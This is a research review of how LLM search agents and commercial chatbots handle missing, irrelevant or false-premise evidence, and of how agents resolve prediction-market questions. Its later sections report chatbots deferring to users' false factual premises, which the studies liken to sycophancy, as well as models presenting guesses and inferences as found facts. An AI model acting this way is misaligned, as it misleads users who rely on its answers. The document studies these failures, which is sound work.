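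Chandradevan and colleagues also deleted the evidence, which made the questions unanswerable. Of the answers that agents still gave, 65% copied words from an irrelevant passage in the search results. When the search tool instead returned an empty list with no message, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 14% to 91%, averaged over two sets of questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 28% to 48.5%. Keeping the irrelevant passages and putting a low-confidence warning above them helped much less, with rates of only 18% and 29%.

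This seems to conflict with Pagadala and colleagues' finding that two models were more cautious when given on-topic text than when given no text. But their "no evidence" test involved no search, so the models had little reason not to answer from memory, whereas an empty list of results shows an agent that its search found nothing.

### True answers to the wrong question

A document can be accurate and still mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The answer is 123, but a document in the search results correctly gives the 2023 figure, which is 108. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent, answered 108, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 123.

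The researchers call this failure lazy grounding. To measure it, they ran three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with and without added documents that answered a nearby question. The documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0% on one benchmark. Depending on the combination, the agents gave the nearby question's answer in 5–36% of runs.

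Results varied widely around this average. Accuracy fell by clearly more than chance would explain in six of the 12 combinations. In another, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3%, apparently because it sometimes used the nearby answer as a clue. For instance, when a question asked for the main character of a video game, a document that named the game helped the model identify the character.

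The researchers ran each question with and without the extra documents, so the fall in accuracy is good evidence that the documents caused errors. It doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary searches, since the researchers supplied ten of these documents for every question. Some of the documents may also have been false. Three annotators checked 40 of the nearby answers and could confirm only 34, though none of the 40 was a correct answer to the original question.

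When a question is about a dated event, an agent may rely on an article about the right kind of event in the wrong year. GPT-3 made a similar mistake when it named Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned the year before, and tests of commercial chatbots on recent news have found answers taken from the wrong source. If the minister's predecessor resigned on 2 December last year, an agent may find a report of that resignation and give its date. Checking whether the page is reliable won't reveal the mistake, because the page is correct. The agent has to check the name and the year against the question. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to make this kind of check, it gave the nearby answer in 14.3% of runs, compared with 20.7% without the instruction.

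### Finding a page, opening it and using it

An agent can find the right page and still fail to answer. In another experiment, with 25 or 26 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36–46% of runs. A user who saw the results might assume the agent had read the top one.

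When the researchers instead put the decisive passage directly into the prompt, accuracy was 51 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22 points higher for Nemotron than with an irrelevant passage in the same place. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned nothing, even though it had the evidence it needed from the start. The same outcome accounted for most of the losses on HopRefusalBench.

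Nemotron answered 89% of the same questions correctly when it received the same passages without a search tool, but only about 40% with the tool. The tool probably caused part of the drop, but the researchers also moved the passages to a different part of the prompt, and Nemotron did worse with that placement even without search.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, traced six agents on all the BrowseComp-Plus questions without intervening. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to answer and others didn't. Those that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. For five of the six agents, more than half of all errors came from never finding such a document.

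Comparing agents on the same question rules out the explanation that some questions are easier. But agents that search better may also read better, so finding the document may not explain the whole difference. Wrong runs were two to three times as long as right ones, but partly because agents keep searching when they haven't found the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the number of searches as a symptom rather than a cause. Most runs that found useful evidence found it early, so a long search that has found nothing useful is a reason to try a different approach or stop.

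### Queries that start from a guess

In *LiveBrowseComp*, researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu traced where agents' queries came from. They attributed a query to the model if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and to retrieval if that information first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% later in the search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* puts the share at 70–80% by the end.

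Searching for "transport minister resigns expenses scandal" is a reasonable way to test a guess, but it can miss a resignation for health reasons, and its results will be about scandals whether or not the minister resigned.

The researchers also measured how often agents used evidence that supported the right answer, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 24.7–32.2% for the four models tested. GLM-5.1 had the lowest rate, yet it was the most accurate of the six agents that Liu and colleagues traced on the same benchmark, at 74.1%. Each question has several supporting documents, and an agent may need only one of them or may return to one after more than three rounds, so a low rate doesn't mean that agents ignored the evidence behind most of their answers.

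In the earlier test in which the researchers removed the supporting documents, the share of questions that a model got right at least once in four attempts averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with search but without those documents. However, the prompts also differed. Models without search were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while models with search were told to check several sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the lost answers may therefore have been guesses that the models rightly withheld, but we can't tell how many because the scores count only right answers.

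### Questions about the last 90 days

All of these traces used BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions models can often answer from memory. LiveBrowseComp itself contains 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. The facts come from news and from databases of films, games, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws. The questions exclude world-famous events and facts likely to change during the 90 days. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes a similar approach with 800 automatically generated questions in English and Chinese, so that new ones can replace old ones.

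Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of the LiveBrowseComp questions correctly. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), compared with 51–77% on the older BrowseComp benchmark. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last of the 11 on BrowseComp, where GLM-5.1 was among the leaders, but it scored higher than GLM-5.1 on LiveBrowseComp, 37.6% to 33.9%.

The new questions don't seem to be harder to research. People using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, having agreed to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The models' lower scores on the new questions therefore suggest that knowledge from training had helped them on BrowseComp. Such knowledge can help even when an agent searches, by suggesting what to look for. For an event after the training cutoff, the agent must rely much more on what it finds.

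LiveBrowseComp doesn't report how often agents abstained on the questions they failed to answer. But its scores suggest that a failed search may be only weak evidence that an obscure event didn't happen. If an agent finds such an event 43% of the time when it has happened, an event that was 50% likely before the search is still 36% likely after the agent finds nothing. A plain question about whether a minister resigned should be much easier than these puzzles, which combine several clues, so a failed search would normally be stronger evidence that she didn't.

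## Settling dated yes-or-no questions

Most of the questions discussed so far ask for a fact, such as a name or a date. Some search agents have the narrower task of deciding, after a deadline, whether an event happened within a stated period, as in "Did the minister resign between 1 and 31 December?" Betting exchanges and forecasting platforms call this resolving a question, and they can't pay winners or score forecasts until somebody has done it.

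A question that asks whether someone resigned doesn't presuppose that they did, so the agent has no false premise to accept. It still has to decide what to conclude if its search finds no evidence of a resignation. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", it can't report that it found nothing.

### Resolving and forecasting

On 1 December, a forecaster can only give a probability that a minister will resign that month. If the forecast is 20%, a single outcome is little evidence of whether it was good, so researchers judge a forecaster's calibration over many questions. By January the outcome is fixed, and a resolver has to find out what happened and apply the question's exact terms. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compares resolving a question to fact-checking.

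Good forecasting habits can mislead a resolver. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that both forecasts and resolves questions. They tell their forecasting models to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. After the deadline, slow change is still a reason to expect a "no", but the resolver may be able to look up the answer.

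"Yes" and "no" also need different evidence. One reliable, dated report of the resignation is enough to settle "yes", but "no" means that it didn't happen on any day in the period. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether at least two women appeared on the cover of TIME magazine between two dates. Finding two such covers settles "yes", but "no" requires checking every cover.

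Occasionally an event settles the answer as "no" before the deadline. If the question is whether a candidate will win an election, her withdrawal settles it. A delay doesn't settle a question, since NASA, for example, could call off one launch rehearsal and still complete another in time. Usually nothing happens that anybody would report, so the resolver has to rely on the lack of reports.

An agent that must answer yes or no may answer "no" because it checked an official record or because its searches failed. Anyone who later uses the answers to score forecasts cannot tell from the "no" alone which happened.

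### A system that resolves its own questions

In late September 2025, Bosse and colleagues gave search agents 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, as starting points for forecasting questions. The agents wrote 14,073 questions, with deadlines up to 31 December. Other agents rated each question for quality, clarity and whether an agent could resolve it. Filtering on these ratings and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

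In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved every question. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed. The system resolved 29.1% of the questions "yes" and 70.6% "no". It annulled the other five, declaring them impossible to resolve.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had made four errors: a false "yes", a false "no" and two questions that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. That is a good result, but the filter had kept only questions that an agent rated "very certainly" resolvable.

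The system was weakest at annulling questions that had no answer. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions because the required data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection. The system annulled only one of the three. All five of its annulments in the full set came from Opus 4.5, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. The prompt probably contributed, since it required agents to resolve each question to yes or no and put reasons for annulment in a separate field about weaknesses.

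### Greenland and the sanctions list

Bosse and colleagues contrast two questions on which an agent might find nothing. The first is whether the United States attacked Greenland. An attack would be widely reported, so an agent that finds no news of one can safely answer "no".

The second question is whether the US Treasury's sanctions office added at least five people or organisations connected to Venezuela to its main list, under either of two executive orders, between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly. The researchers point out that finding no Google results suggesting such additions doesn't mean there were none. News reports rarely group additions to the list by executive order, so a search could easily miss them.

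The Bayesian formula for an empty search shows how much this matters. Suppose 30% of the events in question happen. If searches find 99% of the events that happen, a "no" based on an empty search is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they find only 20%, it is wrong about 26% of the time.

The answer to the sanctions question was public, and the Treasury's list is a complete record that can justify a "no", but the list was difficult to consult. Bosse and colleagues report that nearly all the agents they had used struggled with search forms and with pages that load content only after a click; OpenAI's Operator was the exception. This does little harm for most questions, because the same information appears in several places.

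An agent also has to check what a source showed during the period in question. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any of that year's road-safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini 3 Pro answered after seeing that the current page was last updated within that period, although an update date doesn't show what changed. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from that period.

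### Kalshi questions with fixed evidence

Kota used 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events and its staff rule on the outcomes. Of these questions, 59.0% had resolved "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get that score.

In this study, Kota ran one web query per question and gave the same results, at most ten sources, to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. The models did no searching themselves. Each had to answer yes or no and state its confidence, using its best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous.

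| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always "no" | 59.0% |
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of the three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.11% |

Weighted voting produced only 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek alone. Voting corrects errors that the models don't share, but when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three models used the same sources, so they were missing the same facts.

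In Kota's study, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading one another's reasoning, for a net loss of two correct ones. Most of the drop after discussion must therefore have come from something other than confident models talking others out of right answers, which is the cause Kota gives.

When the three models agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.87% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions, and Kota proposes settling them automatically and sending the rest to people. Kota set the confidence cutoff on the same questions, so accuracy on new ones could be a little lower. Agreement alone is a much weaker safeguard, since all three models gave the same wrong answer on 114 of the 203 questions the majority vote got wrong.

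### A missing report read as "no"

Kota sorts the errors into five types: missing evidence, mistakes about time, invented claims or interpretations, misreadings that all the models share, and errors that spread through discussion. The study doesn't count how often each type occurs. It illustrates the first four types with one question each, and on all four questions the models answered "no" when the right answer was "yes".

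In the example of missing evidence, the question was whether the actor Glen Powell hosted an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*, which he did. The ten sources listed hosts of that season but didn't mention him, and all three models took his absence as proof that he hadn't hosted. The models that Min and colleagues tested often made the same mistake when they saw only some of the titles in a conference's proceedings.

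In the example of a mistake about time, the question was whether the S&P 500 share index rose above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast doesn't show what the index did, but still answered "no". Sources written before the period began could not have reported the outcome, so the lack of a reported rise was not evidence for "no". A table of past prices would have settled the question, and Kota suggests sending such questions to a price database instead of a search engine.

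A missing report also explains the example of a shared misreading. The question was whether the first budget bill of a certain type to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered "no" because none of the sources said the bill had become law.

Kota argues that the forced choice contributed to such errors and proposes letting models abstain. A model that had found only forecasts could then abstain. If two models abstained and one answered "yes", the question would go to a person. Some unanimous wrong answers would also become mixed votes, which a person would check.

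This seems right, but Kota hasn't tested it, and an option to abstain would help only when a model detects the gap in its evidence. The models did detect it in the share index question, but in the Glen Powell question they treated the lists as sufficient evidence and might well have answered "no" even if they could have abstained.

Abstention also helps little when people disagree about what counts as the event. Users of Polymarket, another betting platform, bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who decided on "no".

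Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models resolve 259 disputed Polymarket questions using web search. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final outcome on 89.58% of them. This figure measures agreement with the voters, who may be wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but a prompt can't guarantee that they complied.

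### "Not resolvable" as a third answer

CruxBench tests whether models can think of informative questions. For a bet on whether items stolen from the Louvre would be returned, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect. Eight models each wrote 293 such questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved them by searching a news database.

Dai and colleagues told this resolver not to guess or infer. It had to return "not resolvable" if the data were missing, the evidence was indirect, the sources conflicted or it couldn't establish an exact time. But the instructions also allowed "no" when the period had ended without the event. They included no way to distinguish that case from missing evidence, so the resolver had to judge when a lack of evidence was enough to answer "no".

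It evidently treated a lack of evidence as a "no" fairly often. The published figures imply that it answered "no" to about 70% of the questions it could resolve, almost the same share as Bosse and colleagues' system. Some of these answers may rest on explicit evidence, but probably not all.

The resolver returned "not resolvable" for 192 of the 2,344 questions, or 8.2%. The rate ranged from 4.8% for questions written by Claude Opus 4.6 to 14.0% for those written by Llama 3.3 70B. Dai and colleagues keep these questions in the benchmark and give them a score of zero, so that a model can't gain by writing vague ones.

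In a sample of 50 unresolvable questions, half depended on data that the resolver couldn't get, such as daily figures from a live dashboard. Another 18% had the wrong timing, for example when the official figures came out after the period ended. The other 32% concerned events that are hard to observe, including negatives that nobody can verify, like the one about TIME covers. That is about 2.6% of all questions.

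People who checked about 20 questions per model found that 96.9% of the resolver's labels were right. Bosse and colleagues report about 95%, but the two sets of questions differ too much to tell which rule works better.

*LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia entries written by a language model. Under its fact-checking prompt, a claim that the evidence doesn't mention is labelled "insufficient", never "refuted". This rule suits its purpose, because a checker without it would count every gap in the evidence as a factual error. A resolver that followed the rule couldn't answer that the United States had not attacked Greenland unless it found a source that stated or implied this.

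### Defaulting to "no" or abstaining

The two policies make different errors and skew a dataset in opposite directions. The table shows this for two invented sets of 1,000 questions each. In both sets, 30% of the events happened. In the well-covered set, searches find reports of 90% of the events that happened and explicit evidence against 40% of those that didn't. In the poorly covered set, these figures are 50% and 10%. The example assumes there are no false reports.

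| Set | When there is no explicit evidence | Questions settled | Wrong answers | Share of "yes" among settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Answer "no" | 1,000 | 30 | 27% |
| Well covered | Abstain | 550 | 0 | 49% |
| Poorly covered | Answer "no" | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Poorly covered | Abstain | 220 | 0 | 68% |

Defaulting to "no" settles every question but misses events that happened. It works tolerably for well-covered events, where 97% of the answers are right. For poorly covered events, it gives the wrong answer to half of the questions that should be settled "yes", and a forecaster who correctly predicted one of those events loses points.

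Abstaining avoids these errors in the example, but the questions it leaves unsettled are mostly about events that didn't happen, because those leave less evidence. If researchers drop these questions, "yes" answers will be overrepresented in the rest, and a forecaster that leans towards "yes" will score too well. The same skew can arise when a model writes questions from news articles after the fact. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that such questions are mostly about things that happened, and that a forecaster who knows this has an unfair advantage.

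Researchers can reduce the skew by deciding whether a question is checkable before anyone looks for the answer. If they drop the question about TIME covers only when the resolver fails to find two women, they lose the "no" outcomes and keep the "yes" ones, whereas dropping it in advance removes both equally. Bosse and colleagues' filter screens questions in advance, and the expert found only one false "no" among 100 questions that had passed it. Defaulting to "no" is defensible for questions like these. But the sanctions question also passed the filter, so some questions will still need a third answer.

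Models respond differently to an instruction to abstain when the evidence is incomplete. When Min and colleagues stated their rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to every question about real conference proceedings, even when it had the complete index. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" for 97% of the partial lists. Developers therefore need to test a resolver on questions with known answers, including some where the evidence justifies a "no" and some where it doesn't.

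The right policy also depends on the consequences of a mistake. On a betting exchange, a false "no" means the wrong people get paid, so it is usually worth delaying payment while a person checks. Under Kota's rule, people would have to check 626 of the 1,189 questions. That would take about 136 hours at 13 minutes per question, the time Bosse and colleagues' expert needed.

Whichever policy a system uses, it can store the basis of each answer next to the label. Bosse and colleagues already ask their agents to list every search and link they used. For the question about the minister, the entry might be "no, official record of departures complete to 31 December" or "no report found in six news searches". Anyone who later scores forecasts could then keep the answer based on the official record and recheck the one based on news searches.

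## Tests of commercial chatbots on fresh news

Researchers built most of the search agents described so far, and many of those agents searched a fixed collection of documents. Most people instead use commercial chatbots, whose makers choose the search engine, the sources it can reach and the instructions the model follows. *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) tested six of these chatbots on questions about the same day's news. The best chatbot answered about 95% of the questions correctly. On questions with a false detail, scores ranged from 19% to 70%, but the scoring makes those figures hard to interpret.

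### Same-day questions from the BBC

From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected each day's top stories from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, or 2,100 in all. Each question began with the date, offered five options and asked for a detail from one article, such as a figure, a place or a time. One asked why NASA had cut short a launch rehearsal for its Artemis II mission earlier that month, and the answer was a hydrogen leak. Fixed options let the researchers score 12,600 replies automatically, whereas journalists who audit chatbots grade free-form replies by hand.

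On average, the six chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly. The table shows each chatbot's score and the results of a smaller test on 6 April, in which the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. The last column gives ranges because three judge models graded those replies separately. All figures are percentages.

| Model | 14 days, with options | 6 April, with options | 6 April, without options |
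|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 92.7 | 78.0–78.7 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 78.7–79.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 97.0 | 82–86 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 93.3 | 75.3–76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 64.7–66.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 69.3 | 45.3–47.3 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other five languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. The gap arose partly because the BBC's Hindi service carried more local stories, and perhaps partly because the researchers sent every query from servers in the United States. Even so, a chatbot's failure to find a report is probably weaker evidence that an event didn't happen when coverage would be mainly in Hindi than when it would be in English.

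The study scored an answer as correct if it matched the BBC article, which usually but not always meant that the answer was right. One question asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl, and the BBC's figure was 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro found that this was roughly the average audience for the whole game. For the show itself, it found 128.2 million in one set of ratings and 135 million in several news outlets. Of those two figures, only 135 million was among the options, so Gemini chose it and got no credit. Grok 4 calculated from season-by-season figures that *Dawson's Creek* averaged 4.95 million viewers, and lost a mark because the BBC had written "about six million". The researchers acknowledge that cases like the *Dawson's Creek* question have a limited but real effect on the scores.

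### What search and the answer options contributed

The researchers also switched off web search for four of the chatbots and repeated the English-language questions. Accuracy fell to 51–61%, a drop of between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 (Grok 4). Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models could still get many answers right from their training and the answer options.

Without search, models do much worse on free-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested nine models without search on 200 free-answer questions about news from November and December 2025. The smallest model scored 3.5%, and the others scored between 10% and 21.5%. These questions were also harder because each drew on several articles, so the lack of answer options explains only part of the difference.

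Some of the correct answers in *LiveNewsBench* were inferences. One question asked which American agency carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, and several models named the CIA, apparently because it has a long history of covert operations abroad. The benchmark uses SimpleQA's grading instructions, so a model gets the same mark whether or not it labels the answer as an inference.

In the test on 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues compared 850 pairs of replies. Overall accuracy was 86.9% with multiple-choice options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on which judge graded the replies. They conclude that the multiple-choice scores are an upper limit on how accurate the chatbots would be in ordinary use.

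The grading instructions required judges to mark replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. Honest abstentions may therefore account for some of the 16-point drop, but the study doesn't report how many there were. The multiple-choice version gave the chatbots no way to abstain. Neither version gave credit for admitting a failed search, which is the accuracy-only scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

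The researchers also write that the chatbots ranked in the same order in both versions, but their published figures put Claude second with options and fourth without. With options, Claude led Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by only one question out of 150, so the order of these three means little.

### Where the wrong answers came from

The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers over the 14 days. Three language models sorted these into eight types, and the majority decided.

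| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: used a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Answer formatting: had the right information but gave a malformed reply | 137 | 9.2% |
| Inference override: preferred its own reasoning to what it had found | 123 | 8.2% |
| Wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
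| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused times or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

**Retrieval failure.** During a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a town councillor waited for news of his wife. Gemini 3 Pro was asked when he learned that she was safe, which according to the BBC was after 17:00. Gemini found that the shooting began at 13:20 and that the lockdown lasted "more than two hours", and from this it inferred a time of about 15:30. The study doesn't assign this example to a type, but it fits here because Gemini's reply gives no source for the time itself.

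**Source divergence.** A BBC Hindi article reported that 7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. GPT-5 found an English-language shipping site that gave the share as about 10%, and chose 10%. A user who checked the citation would find that it supported the figure.

One article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles. The researchers describe a model that used the standard figure of 4,096 km instead and so chose the wrong option. They treat this as closely related to inference override. The model's answer was arguably better than the article's, and the researchers list the question as ambiguous.

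Only 1.8% of errors are labelled as confusion about time, but Suzgun and colleagues say this understates the problem because many such errors are counted as source divergence instead. In one Turkish question, the correct date for a ceremony was 4 February 2021. GPT-5 gave 4 February 2023 in its explanation and then chose the nearest option, 6 February 2023. In another question, GPT-5 searched for how many people Morocco had evacuated from a flooded city. The BBC reported about 180,000, but GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, apparently from earlier in the floods. That figure wasn't an option, so it chose 10,000. An option to abstain might have prevented this answer.

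The two retrieval types account for 71.5% of all errors, and the researchers conclude that better search would help more than better reasoning. This is plausible, but models write the search queries and choose which results to use, so a retrieval error can still come from the model. The labels are also rough, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, no two judges agreed, and the label was chosen by a fixed order of priority.

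The total also mostly reflects the weaker chatbots. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o mini made about 43% of the errors and GPT-5 another 21%. The stronger chatbots may fail in different ways. For example, inference override made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but less than 10% for each of the other models.

Some retrieval failures may have legal causes. Claude never cited the BBC, and the two OpenAI models almost never did, while 28.5% of Grok 4's replies cited it. The BBC forbids many AI companies to collect its articles, and chatbots from companies that comply will find less of its reporting. Missing BBC articles usually does little harm, because other outlets carry the same facts. But if only one publisher has reported an event, a chatbot may say "I found no report" only because its maker has no access to that publisher.

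### Questions with one false detail

For the false-premise test, Gemini 3 Flash altered 100 of the English-language questions, drawn from four days. Each altered question contained one false detail, such as the wrong person or time, and had a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". The researchers tested four chatbots, leaving out GPT-4o mini because it already did poorly on unaltered questions and Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the alterations.

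The researchers measured how often a chatbot chose the right option (accuracy) and how often its reply explicitly pointed out or corrected the false detail (detection).

| Model | Accuracy, sound questions | Accuracy, altered questions | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

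With 100 questions per model, small differences such as 80% against 78% could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5's results are clearly the worst on both measures. GPT-5 was not necessarily guessing, even though its 19% is close to the 16.7% expected from random guesses among six options, because a model that fell for every false detail would score zero.

One altered question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe in California, stated that the authorities had confirmed the deaths of all nine missing people, then asked how a sheriff had described the group of six survivors. The BBC article instead described the nine victims as six friends, including a pair of sisters, and three mountain guides. One answer option repeats this description word for word. A chatbot that finds the right article and looks for matching words will choose that option, applying the description of the victims to the supposed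 survivors. Better search wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the chatbot already has the right page and needs to check whom it describes.

However, the question contains an unintended clue. Each of the first five options describes nine people, such as "Seven members of a ski club and two park rangers", presumably because they were written for a question about the victims. None can describe a group of six, so a chatbot could rule out all five without searching by adding up the numbers.

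The premise is also better described as unsupported than false. There were six survivors, but the article didn't say who they were. "Insufficient information" is the right reply for an agent that has read only this article. A chatbot that had found a good description of the survivors elsewhere couldn't have given it, because the options didn't include it.

If questions with false premises are rare, an ordinary accuracy score would barely reveal the problem. If they made up one in twenty questions, GPT-5 would score 84.6% instead of 88%, even though the people who ask them are the ones who have a false belief to correct.

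### Which option counted as right

The researchers give two definitions of a correct reply to an altered question. When they introduce the test, they count a reply as correct if the chatbot either rejects the false premise or recovers the true facts. In the caption to their chart of detection and accuracy, they define accuracy as whether the model abstains. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, has the same ambiguity. It calls the measure "adversarial (or abstention) accuracy" but attributes Grok 4's high score to recovering the correct facts.

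An example in the study's appendix shows how these definitions lead to different marks. The question asks for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., on the premise that he has died at the age of 84. He is alive, and the person who died was his father, the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson. The father was born Jesse Louis Burns, which is option D, but the answer key requires option F, which in this question is "None of the above".

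The table shows how four possible replies would probably score.

| Reply | Option | Accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was his father who died, and he was born Jesse Louis Burns." | D | Wrong | Yes |
| "Jesse Jackson Jr. is alive, so none of these fits." | F | Right | Yes |
| "I can't confirm any of these names." | F | Right | No |
| "Jesse Louis Jackson." | A | Wrong | No |

The reply in the top row is the most helpful to a user because it corrects the mistake and answers what the user presumably meant to ask, but it still counts as wrong. GPT-5 chose option A and wrote that the son's birth name was Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. It cited pages about the son that support this but did not mention that he was alive.

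Another altered question concerns Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. It asks what share of the plan's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The researchers present the 53% option as the trap, so even a chatbot that gave the figure and corrected its source would probably be marked wrong.

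The study prints the answer key for only one altered question, so a recovered fact may sometimes have counted as correct. But the caption and all three published examples suggest that the sixth option was normally the correct answer. If so, the researchers misinterpret the gap between detection and accuracy.

They argue that noticing a false premise and finding the correct answer are partly independent abilities, with Claude better at the former and Grok at the latter. If both measures cover the same 100 questions, Claude pointed out the false detail in at least 32 questions where its answer was marked wrong (78 minus 46). The figure is at least 25 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17 for GPT-5. Some of these replies may have recovered the true fact, as in the top row of the table, and others may have given a wrong one. A chatbot may also have chosen its option before noticing the problem. On a question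 with no false premise, about an Indian intelligence service, GPT-5 similarly answered A and then explained why D was correct.

Grok 4 chose the right option at least 11 times without pointing out the false detail. If the right option was the sixth one, Grok abstained on those questions and did not recover any facts. It may have searched for the event as described and reported finding no match. That reply is justified when the premise is unsupported, but it is less informative than a correction.

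The results therefore show that pointing out a false detail and choosing the sixth option are different behaviours, but not that Claude is bad at finding the truth once it has noticed a mistake. To test that, the researchers could let the chatbots reply freely and have graders check separately whether each reply corrects the premise, gives the true fact and cites a source for it.

The questions with sound premises had only five options, which did not include "Insufficient information", so the test also can't show whether Grok 4 would have chosen it when the answer was available.

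### Deferring to the user's facts

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the chatbots treat the user's account of an event as established, then search for material that fits it. They compare this to sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with a user's opinions, except that here the model accepts the user's factual claims. GPT-5's reply about Jesse Jackson Jr. fits this description, since GPT-5 looked up the person named in the question without checking whether he had died.

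In support, the researchers report that Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20% of the false premises and GPT-5 accepted 64%. They counted a premise as accepted whenever the chatbot didn't explicitly point out the false detail. By this count Grok 4 accepted 41%, but it chose the right option on at least 11 of those 41 questions. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how often the chatbots accepted a false premise.

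Researchers also can't tell from the replies when the deference began. A chatbot might have put the false detail into its search query and found only pages that seemed to fit, or it might have found a page that contradicted the detail and ignored it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the queries a chatbot writes for the sound and altered versions of a question. To learn whether search increases or reduces deference, they would also need to ask the altered questions with search switched off, which the study did not do. The format may also encourage deference, because most of the options assume the false detail is true.

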